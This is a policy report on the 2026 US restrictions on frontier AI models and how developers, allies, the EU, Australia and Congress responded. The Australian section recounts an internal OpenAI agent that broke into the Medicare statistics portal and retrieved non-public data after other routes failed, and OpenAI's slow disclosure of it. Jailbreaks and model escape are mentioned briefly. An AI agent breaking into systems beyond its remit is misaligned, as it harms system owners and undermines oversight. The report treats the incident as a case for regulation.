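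The slowdown could be a delayed effect of the suspension, since customers who lost trust in June might have spent less over the summer. But Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* doesn't mention the suspension and gives other explanations: customers disliked several of the company's recent models, Fable had problems with data retention, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and demand may dip in summer. If the suspension did reduce sales, the effect was too small to separate from that of ordinary competition.

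### Who gains from a closed gate?

Restricting a model's release can give companies with early access an advantage over their competitors. The executive order justifies early access for trusted partners on the grounds of critical infrastructure security, but companies can also use a general-purpose model to write software, analyse contracts and do research. The 20 partners in the GPT-5.6 preview could use the model 13 days before their competitors. That is probably too short a lead to win a market, and nobody has shown that a partner gained customers this way. The advantage would grow if previews became longer or included the same companies every time.

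Developers can also gain from gating if they learn the rules before their competitors do. Semafor reported that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the August briefings on the review framework, according to Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

On 9 September a coalition from left and right asked President Trump to publish the framework. Rocco, in *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House*, counts 28 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity, the free-market R Street Institute and, from the left, the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the groups argue that a framework known only to the largest companies could distort the market and "enable regulatory capture", in which regulated companies shape the rules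 for their own benefit. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts for security reasons, but wanted the standards, requirements and process made public.

The framework reportedly exempts open models, and Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that it also exempts cheaper products, so most small developers would never face a review. They may even benefit when the leading model is reviewed, since a 30-day wait gives its competitors a month to catch up.

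The disadvantage falls on a narrower group. A start-up whose next closed model might be covered can't budget for the secure facilities, staff restrictions and record-keeping that the framework requires, while OpenAI and Anthropic can. A company building open models can't show its investors how firm the exemption is. Both problems arise because the framework is secret, and publishing it would mostly fix them without shortening any review.

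The Semafor column partly defends the secrecy. It suggests that there isn't much of a safety test to hide yet, and that the real purpose is to give the government a head start on new capabilities, including offensive ones it would want to keep private. That could justify withholding the details of tests, which the coalition had already conceded, but it doesn't explain why a company should have to guess whether the framework applies to it.

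National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that open-source developers take part in the clearinghouse for software flaws, though he didn't name any, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. But sharing information about flaws with the government doesn't by itself tell developers how officials will judge a model.

Ending the exemption would hurt open-source developers more than closed ones. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* points out that open developers find it much harder to comply with export controls and licensing because they can't choose their users. Closed developers could comply with a uniform rule at some cost, but the same rule would come close to banning open ones.

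Competitors can also use the government against each other. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more when its researchers' report led to the suspension. But Roytburg notes that Amazon also sells rival models through its cloud platform, and Linthicum told her that Amazon would see Anthropic as an enemy in many cases. There is no evidence that Amazon acted to hurt a competitor, and it may simply have been alarmed by what its researchers found. Still, officials issued the order about a day after Amazon's chief executive called, without a published standard for what makes a jailbreak serious. This gives companies a reason to test rivals' models and report flaws to the government.

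### What developers' own gates cost

Anthropic's own gate lasted much longer than either of the government's. Its chosen partners, including some of the largest technology companies and banks, had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public got Fable 5. That is longer than a model typically stays at the top of Epoch's index, and nearly five times as long as the GPT-5.6 preview. Companies that Anthropic left out had no right to an explanation either.

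A developer may also restrict access to protect itself from competitors. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it told users whenever a weaker model answered a request about hacking or biology, but not when it made the same switch for requests that looked like distillation. Researchers complained that this misled users and hampered work on open models. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June, according to the Stimson Center. Stopping distillation can slow the spread of dangerous abilities, but it also protects Anthropic's sales.

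Safeguards can also block defenders. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* reports that, while responding to the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model because the safety filters on American models interfered with its work. The senators' letter mentions this case and suggests that developers may be "overcorrecting" because they can't tell what the government wants. That may be partly right, since Anthropic made Fable 5's filter stricter before the Commerce Department lifted its controls, but developers had already been building such filters for years.

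The main difference is that a business Anthropic turned away in May could buy GPT-5.5, while one that the government turns away from every model above a certain level has to choose among weaker models, open ones and foreign ones.

### The argument from Chinese competition

On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. According to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), it had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 and had beaten the American models on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, who a month earlier had publicly defended the government's action against Anthropic, called the release "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He warned that other countries would not follow American rules if Americans slowed themselves down.

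American gating can't have led to the development of Kimi K3, because the model came out only five weeks after the Commerce Department's order and models take much longer than that to build. Sacks described a future risk that American companies may release their models later than they could, and that customers may switch away from them.

A review on its own would make only a modest difference to timing. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. If each American model came out 30 days later, the average gap between public releases would shrink from seven months to about six, and the smallest from four to about three. The underlying research gap wouldn't change. But if Kimi K3 did match a model from early June, the gap in general ability may already be much shorter than Epoch's average, and a 30-day delay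 would matter more. Kimi K3 did far worse in the cyber tests, where the security case for gating is strongest.

Customers may switch to Chinese models for reasons other than quality. In June, a company that lost access to Fable 5 could find better replacements among American models than among Chinese ones. Opus 4.8 scored 158.3 on Epoch's index, while Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, one of the strongest Chinese models then available, scored 153.2. But a downloaded Chinese model was cheap, and the US government could not turn it off.

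The senators' most striking evidence of switching is that the share price of a Chinese AI company under American export restrictions roughly doubled after the suspension. They didn't name the company. The rise shows that investors expected the company to do better, but it doesn't show that customers moved, and it may have had other causes. Z.ai, for example, released its GLM-5.2 model four days after the order.

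Restrictions also encourage people to build ways around them. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes Fugu, a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI designed to work around access restrictions. Fugu coordinates several models on one task, and Sakana AI reported that it matched Mythos and Fable. If that self-reported result is accurate, gating American models will have helped create a competitor without denying anyone the capability.

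### The argument from concentrated power

The Stimson Center argues that limiting access gives control over AI to a few companies and federal agencies and leaves everyone else dependent on their judgement. This objection would apply even if gating caused no delays or lost sales. The center accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. But it worries that other companies could later use the precedent to decide who gets AI and what kind of answers they receive, and that the government could use reviews and export controls to discipline companies that displease it.

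The article also argues that restricting models takes money and attention away from repairing the systems that attackers target. It cites the administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's 2027 budget. A government could restrict models and still fund the repairs, but officials who believe they have kept a dangerous model away from attackers may feel less urgency about repairing those systems.

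Gating also widens the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can use. While a model waits for approval, its developer can usually keep using it, including to help build the next one. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is to use its AI to speed up its own AI research, and the company says it will lose to rivals if that fails. If that works, a developer can spend each month of waiting using the model to speed up its research, while the public can't use it. The government gets early access too, so two of the most powerful parties gain from a delay that puts everyone else at a disadvantage.

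The size of this gap is uncertain, because outsiders can't score a model they can't use. At the current rate, a 30-day review would widen it by only about 1.2 points on Epoch's index. A developer's own decisions can widen it far more, as when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks. The review framework may narrow the advantage a little, because it asks developers to limit which employees can use a model during the review.

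Leaving the decision to developers would also concentrate power. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of shares will let Anthropic's founders largely run the company indefinitely. Government gating shifts some of that power from unelected company leaders to officials who answer to a president. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether courts, Congress or the public can check how the officials use it. In 2026 all three had little to examine because the framework was secret.

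### Is an attack worse than a delay?

Supporters of gating can reply that a major cyberattack would do far more harm than all these restrictions. In late August, more than 100 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter warning that attacks using AI would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026). Supporters can argue that 18 days without a chatbot is a small loss if the restriction prevents an attack that would shut down hospitals or a power grid.

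The size of the possible disaster doesn't settle the question, because the restriction also has to make it less likely. Roughly, a restriction is worth its cost if

*reduction in the chance of an attack × damage from the attack > cost of the restriction.*

Anthropic took in about $127 million a day from April to June. If the 18-day suspension had stopped all its sales, it would have lost about $2.3 billion. The suspension would then have been worthwhile if it made a hypothetical attack costing $100 billion at least 2.3 percentage points less likely.

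The true cost could be lower, because Anthropic kept selling its other models, or higher, because the estimate leaves out its customers' losses and the lasting uncertainty. Under this method, whether gating was worth its cost depends mostly on the marginal risk, meaning the risk Fable 5 added beyond that of other public models. If Anthropic was right that those models could find the same flaws, gating Fable 5 was not worth even a modest cost.

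The open letter also asks frontier developers to provide "responsible model access" and hands-on support so that defenders can use AI against the new attacks. If government approval were slow or limited to a few users, it would delay the defence that the letter's signatories want.

### Would clear rules cost less?

The senators argued that clear standards would make the country safer, because companies would still have reasons to build and use American models and officials could still act quickly against real dangers. They accepted that gating has costs but blamed most of them on how the government has done it.

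They are probably right about uncertainty. A developer can plan for a known 30-day wait before launch, and customers who haven't received a model can't build on it and then lose it. Linthicum predicted in June that the two sides would make up within 48 hours and then repeat the dispute six weeks later. He was wrong about the timing, but there was no rule anyone could have checked to see that. With a published licence that set a deadline and a clear test, Anthropic's customers would have known what the government could do, when, and how the company could get its product back.

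Clear rules would do less to reduce the other burdens. A compulsory licence would turn an occasional delay into a regular one. It would also bring paperwork, security requirements and legal fees, which a company with $11.6 billion in quarterly revenue can absorb more easily than a start-up. If the licence required control over users, open-weight developers couldn't comply, however clearly officials explained it.

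## How did other countries respond?

A US restriction on a frontier model is also foreign policy, because defenders in allied countries run much of the same software as Americans and face many of the same attackers. The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June applied equally to British, Australian and Chinese security teams. Ten days later, with the controls still in force, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack. They urged leaders to strengthen basic security immediately (Australian Signals Directorate, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026).

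How much an ally loses depends on whose software needs checking. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw in Windows, a hospital in Lyon gets the patch too. But Microsoft is unlikely to check a records system that only French hospitals use. Foreign software makers and national cyber agencies therefore had more to lose in June than ordinary users of American products.

### The EU's negotiations for Mythos

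The European Union spent about five months trying to get access to Mythos. In late May, European Commission officials went to San Francisco to negotiate with Anthropic about joining Project Glasswing, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model, but the two sides still had to settle the terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while Europeans used it.

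Anthropic also needed special permission from the US government, which generally opposed sharing Mythos with foreigners, according to HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz*. OpenAI was already working with the EU by then, under a plan to give trusted users its defensive tools.

The June letter came before ENISA had started work. The EU waited another ten weeks for access after the Commerce Department withdrew the controls, though commentators presumed at the time that it would get its access back. On 10 September Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, the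 latest version.

The export controls explain only part of this delay. They lasted 18 days, while the argument over the type and scope of ENISA's access began before them and continued long after. American influence also continued after the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on its foreign partners. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was due to the US government and how much to the contract.

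Regnier announced access to Mythos for ENISA, an EU agency, but many European companies wanted more. ENISA can learn what the model does and warn others, but a German bank can't use ENISA's access to examine its own code. Some European companies may have had access as individual members of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had extended to more than 15 countries.

### Britain's early access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos before the April announcement, and in early June the British government was the only body outside the United States publicly known to have the model. But AISI lost access in the middle of an evaluation when the June letter arrived. It later tested Mythos 5, but Business Standard reports that a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic declined to comment, so it is unclear whether the company or the US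 government made that decision.

AISI depends on developers' goodwill to test their models, since no British law entitles it to do so. It has kept some of that goodwill, as shown by the results it published on 1 December for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But the US government could block its access to a model even if the developer wanted to cooperate. American officials would then lose AISI's findings too, and AISI has produced much of the public evidence on how dangerous these models are.

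### Inconsistent signals and secret criteria

Two days after the controls ended, the British foreign policy think tank Chatham House made a similar point in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It argues that cutting off foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis, such as a financial crash caused by AI. But its main criticism is that the administration was inconsistent, imposing, easing and then withdrawing the controls in under three weeks. It attributes these changes to anxiety about China, uncertainty about what the models can do, and distrust between the government and the companies.

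Some of the changes had a reason, since Anthropic had built a new classifier by 30 June, and it would be worse if a government never changed its decisions after a problem was fixed. The second letter, of 26 June, is harder to defend to an ally, because officials had decided by then that named organisations could safely use Mythos 5, but every organisation on their list was American.

At the G7 summit in Evian that month, governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced models. Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase fears of a security gap between countries with and without access. A scheme would at least tell allies whether they had access, but the summit did not produce one. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's Dario Amodei there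 but did not discuss the June letter.

RUSI is less concerned with inconsistency than with who makes the decision. It describes what happened as "securitisation", a term from security studies for treating an issue as a threat so urgent that a small circle can decide it outside ordinary politics, without the usual debate and disclosure. Officials had moved the question of who may use a model into that circle. RUSI expects three results:

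- **Fragmentation.** Each developer and government sets its own tiers of access, with no shared criteria and no recourse for those left out.
- **Exclusion.** Other countries respond by building their own models or relying on open ones, many of them Chinese.
- **Capture.** Each developer negotiates alone with the US government, so officials can put pressure on one company at a time.

RUSI accepts that frontier models deserve some attention from security agencies and that governments may have good reasons to test them, but it objects to the secrecy of the American criteria. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model, but only under a published law. If American officials applied a secret threshold the same way every time, they would resolve Chatham House's complaint, which is about inconsistency, but not RUSI's.

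Bharath Reddy, an analyst in India, expected the federal review to become compulsory in practice, as did its American critics. In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an article for the newsletter Technopolitik, he adds that taking part can give a developer a competitive advantage, because the government helps choose which partners get early access.

Reddy also thinks American AI policy has shifted from protecting the public from AI to using AI to strengthen the nation. If he is right, foreigners have little reason to expect their needs to count in a review designed for American advantage. He concludes that the order strengthens the case for AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it depends on. This is one analyst's reading, not the Indian government's position.

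### What would a national model fix?

The most detailed assessment of AI sovereignty after the June suspension is *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper by two University of Surrey researchers that has not been peer reviewed. It starts from the industry's concentration in the United States and China, which control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. Other countries mostly rent access, so their supply depends on foreign companies and governments.

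In June, the letter cut off that supply faster than any government could buy a replacement, and customers who used the models through large cloud platforms lost access at the same time as everyone else. The US government can also restore access selectively and attach conditions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. Attackers can still use open-weight models or get around the rules with ordinary commercial accounts, so a country could lose the best defensive tools while facing attackers with nearly equivalent ones.

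Building a national frontier model would remove this exposure, but Woodward and Rogoyski think almost no country can do it. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the normal scale for frontier work in 2026, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts. The cost of the largest training runs has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, so a country that caught up would have to keep spending more to stay level.

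An older level of ability is much cheaper to reach. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level about every eight months, so a determined country can build roughly last year's model. That would be enough for a lot of defensive work, including sorting security logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first. It would not be enough to find the flaws that only the newest models can find. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries buy cheaper forms of control instead:

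| What a country can buy | Rough cost | Problem it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Its own servers running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government cuts off a model |
| Legal control over data, with powers to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work | Foreigners can see sensitive data |
| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | The market neglects local users |
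| Its own testers and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Officials can't judge or operate the models they buy |

Many national programmes are even less independent. According to a think tank index cited in the paper, about 70% of them involve a foreign partner, usually American. India adapts models to its own languages and public services, but its new supercomputer uses Emirati money and American chips. In Britain, according to RUSI, a group including BAE Systems announced a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The figures for Isambard-AI cast doubt on the word "frontier", and Woodward and Rogoyski note that official British documents don't claim that Britain will match the leaders.

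The Australian government told its agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected", according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Woodward and Rogoyski mostly agree. They think spending on patching and passwords almost certainly provides more protection today than spending on training models, but they worry that dependence becomes more dangerous as the models improve.

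### Chinese models as a fallback

Open-weight models are the only fallback that no government can switch off once a country has downloaded them, and many of the best are Chinese. But a country needs computers that can run them. Kimi K3's developer, for example, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised AI chips working together. There were also reports in July that Washington was considering limits on the use of Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to store the weights on their own servers and regularly practise switching to these models.

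Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could limit future releases of Chinese models, perhaps after someone used one to attack Chinese interests. A country that had switched from Anthropic to Moonshot AI would then face Chinese restrictions instead of American ones. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence opinion. Those rules cover services inside China and don't stop a developer from posting model weights for foreigners.

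### Keeping access for allied defenders

Woodward and Rogoyski propose that the US government adopt differential access, which would let selected defenders keep a model when everyone else loses it. The scheme would cover allied countries' cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and the teams that respond to attacks. Under it, an allied agency already using Mythos 5 in June might have kept using the model while Anthropic repaired its safeguards.

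Developers could draw up the list, but the government would have to write the exemption into its rules beforehand. The June letter covered every foreign person, so Anthropic would have broken the law by keeping an allied agency connected without a licence. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise allies to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions and remedies.

Their own example, GPS, suggests that allies might not trust such a promise. The United States stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Choosing the defenders would also cause disputes. The administration's suspicions about a South Korean telecommunications company in the spring showed that it does not automatically trust companies based in allied countries. A guarantee could still be worthwhile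 because it would cost far less than a national frontier model and make a sudden cut-off more embarrassing for Washington.

Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that what happened in June may have been an aberration, but argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. Their evidence is a single episode, and the GPT-5.6 preview two weeks later involved a request about a new model, which took nothing away from existing users.

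### The EU's power to restrict a model

The EU has a legal power of its own to take a model off the market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and Article 93 lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. The process can involve several steps:

1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if there may be a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model and require access to it. Independent experts can do this work on its behalf.
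3. The Commission may open a formal dialogue. If the developer offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding.
4. The Commission can request changes, or ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.
5. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has broad grounds to act under the AI Act, which lets it do so where "necessary and appropriate". It can request measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the EU, but the Act doesn't repeat that condition for withdrawing a model. EU law would still require a withdrawal to be proportionate.

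Under EU law, developers have much clearer procedural rights than Anthropic had in June. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first, but it must then hear the developer promptly and review the measure. The developer can challenge a binding decision in the EU's courts, although this doesn't automatically suspend the decision. The courts can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine. If the Commission had received Amazon's report on Fable 5, it could have acted quickly too, but it would have had to explain what was wrong.

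The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model does not help Europe obtain one that Anthropic or the US government keeps out. Regnier attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, not to a legal demand. RUSI adds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, which may explain why Anthropic was more willing to deal with ENISA.

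### Australia and the Medicare portal

Australia's proposals concern how developers behave, including before they release a model. They followed a break-in on 19 June by an OpenAI agent at a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual public safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health body, it broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

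OpenAI said the agent had read parts of the site's program files and settings and created a small test file, but that its review found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. The break-in happened a week after the Commerce Department cut Australians off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction did not affect it, because the agent belonged to another developer and was not a public product.

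OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past test and training runs, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it sent an email at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of it a week after that.

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory protections and a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. They would have to:

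- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- report incidents to the government rapidly
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- adapt to new standards as the technology changes.

The Australian government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident, which include considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

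In the Medicare case, up to 54 days passed before OpenAI documented the break-in, and at least another 29 before it sent the email. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the second period, because OpenAI had nothing to report during the first. The duty to maintain security controls during development might have shortened the first period, if it required companies to monitor their agents closely enough to notice a break-in.

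The government has not said how it will define a frontier AI company, which incidents companies must report, how quickly they must report them, or how large the penalties will be. It also hasn't decided whether to limit the use of a company's incident reports as evidence against it. Without such a limit, companies might look less carefully for their own failures, but a broad limit could let them escape punishment by reporting those failures. Nothing in the announcement would let the regulator choose which customers get a model, so the proposal is closer to ordinary safety regulation than to the American system of approved partners.

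## What rules are proposed instead, and who supports them?

Many critics of the June export order accept that a government may sometimes have to stop a dangerous model, but they object that officials improvised. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, wrote that the government had relied on possibly questionable powers that were not designed for frontier AI, and had not given the company due process. It said Congress should fix this as soon as possible. By December 2026 several bills and drafts were circulating, but Congress had passed none. The main disagreements are over whether an official may stop a model at all, and how soon a judge can examine the decision.

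### Who wants a power to stop a model?

The most restrictive proposal is a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would impose one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The bill wouldn't by itself determine who may use a model like Fable 5.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed outright licensing in September 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would bar developers from deploying an advanced system until it met federal safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would run the testing programme.

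The Center for American Progress prefers letting a president restrict a model only temporarily. The government would have to disclose the restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to override it. These conditions would apply whichever law officials used and would cover open-weight models. The override may be the weakest condition, because since the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress can reverse an executive decision only through a measure that the president can veto. A president could therefore usually block an override. A restriction that expired unless Congress approved it would avoid this problem.

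In *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for a "fair and clearly defined procedure" to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment. The group would reserve this procedure for the most serious cases, where a developer breaks clear standards or a model poses substantial risks to public safety.

Anthropic, which had to withdraw two models in June, also supports a power to block releases. In an essay that month, Dario Amodei proposed letting the government use this power after a third-party assessment, with protection against favouritism. The company has since given members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Under the bill, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over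 $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it. If this had been law in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would probably have needed a judge's agreement before Fable 5 went offline.

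Amodei went further on 30 November, according to Common Dreams. He outlined risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and independent tests after which the government could block an unsafe model. He also suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. The wait would slow Anthropic's own plan to use AI for AI research, so the proposals aren't simply self-serving, but a company of Anthropic's size can bear such rules more easily than a smaller competitor.

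### Who wants tests without a veto?

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). These may resemble the rules in an earlier document, apparently OpenAI's June blueprint. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of that document by the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before each release. CAISI could not block the model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

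The institute objects that the strength of this gate depends on CAISI's capacity, and that the agency would probably miss some deadlines on its present budget. It also questions the plan to build an industry of private assessors from scratch, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine and government staff might do the work faster and more independently.

A deadline would at least tell a developer the longest it might have to wait to launch. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, had complained about the lack of such certainty. He wrote on 26 June in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the executive order had created an involuntary approval system and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". He added that even the administration did not seem to know what safety standards would satisfy it.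 A published standard would answer that complaint whether or not the government also had a veto.

Clear licensing rules would not satisfy people who oppose licensing in principle, such as Adam Thierer of R Street, who has long argued that innovators should not need permission in advance. Even under clear rules, a licence can be slow to arrive, because the official who issues it will get more blame for a disaster than for a delay. Thierer's side has the stronger case against requiring routine approval for every model, but its case is weaker against an emergency power, which leaves developers free to launch until somebody can show a specific danger.

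The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, has focused on getting a single national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the group's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on its own assumptions.

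### What does the administration want?

Officials have taken incompatible positions. Kevin Hassett drew a comparison with drug approval, while the executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing. In July, a week after Lutnick wrote of approving Fable 5, the White House denied that developers needed permission.

The administration has been more consistent in opposing state rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

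The White House also opposed modest bills from its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, had proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and it died in the state senate. Four months later the Commerce Department ordered restrictions far more severe than anything in the bill. The two decisions are compatible if the White House wants to keep control in Washington without fixed rules, though no official has described the policy that way.

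On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Tam's *United States* lists it among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards. A company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law, though it would be breaking its commitment.

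Trump then named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, as Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026) reports. A president can use such a body to coordinate agencies and pressure companies, but he can't give it the power to block releases unless a statute grants that power.

### What has Congress done?

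Members of Congress began with letters. Two House members from each party sent one in June about the export order, and five Democratic senators sent another in August. Individual members can't compel an agency to answer, but committees can issue subpoenas, and Democrats will control the committees of both chambers from January.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports new Democratic majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Democrats have signalled that they will investigate chip exports, AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. That list does not include the June order or the secret framework, although some members have also promised to examine the White House's ties to industry.

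It is unclear which committee would lead. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the expected House speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to assess the causes of serious AI incidents for Congress.

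Passing a law will be harder than holding hearings. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. On the reported margins, if every Democrat voted in favour, supporters would need 4 Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a Trump veto. Wiblin, who wants strong AI legislation, thinks a veto-proof majority would be hard to reach at today's level of concern. He is more hopeful about narrower measures, such as incident reporting and kill switches, and about adding AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass.

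### How do the bills compare?

The leading House bill started as a much broader draft. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed his executive order. Besides frontier models, it covered workforce training, AI literacy and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Developers would have had to publish safety reports before deploying new frontier models and submit to audits by federally licensed organisations. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives the penalty as $1 million per violation.

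Safety groups objected to the draft's three-year block on state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said it did not justify overriding the states. Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter against the block. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he told a panel in December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

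On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, and Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). By September, the FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

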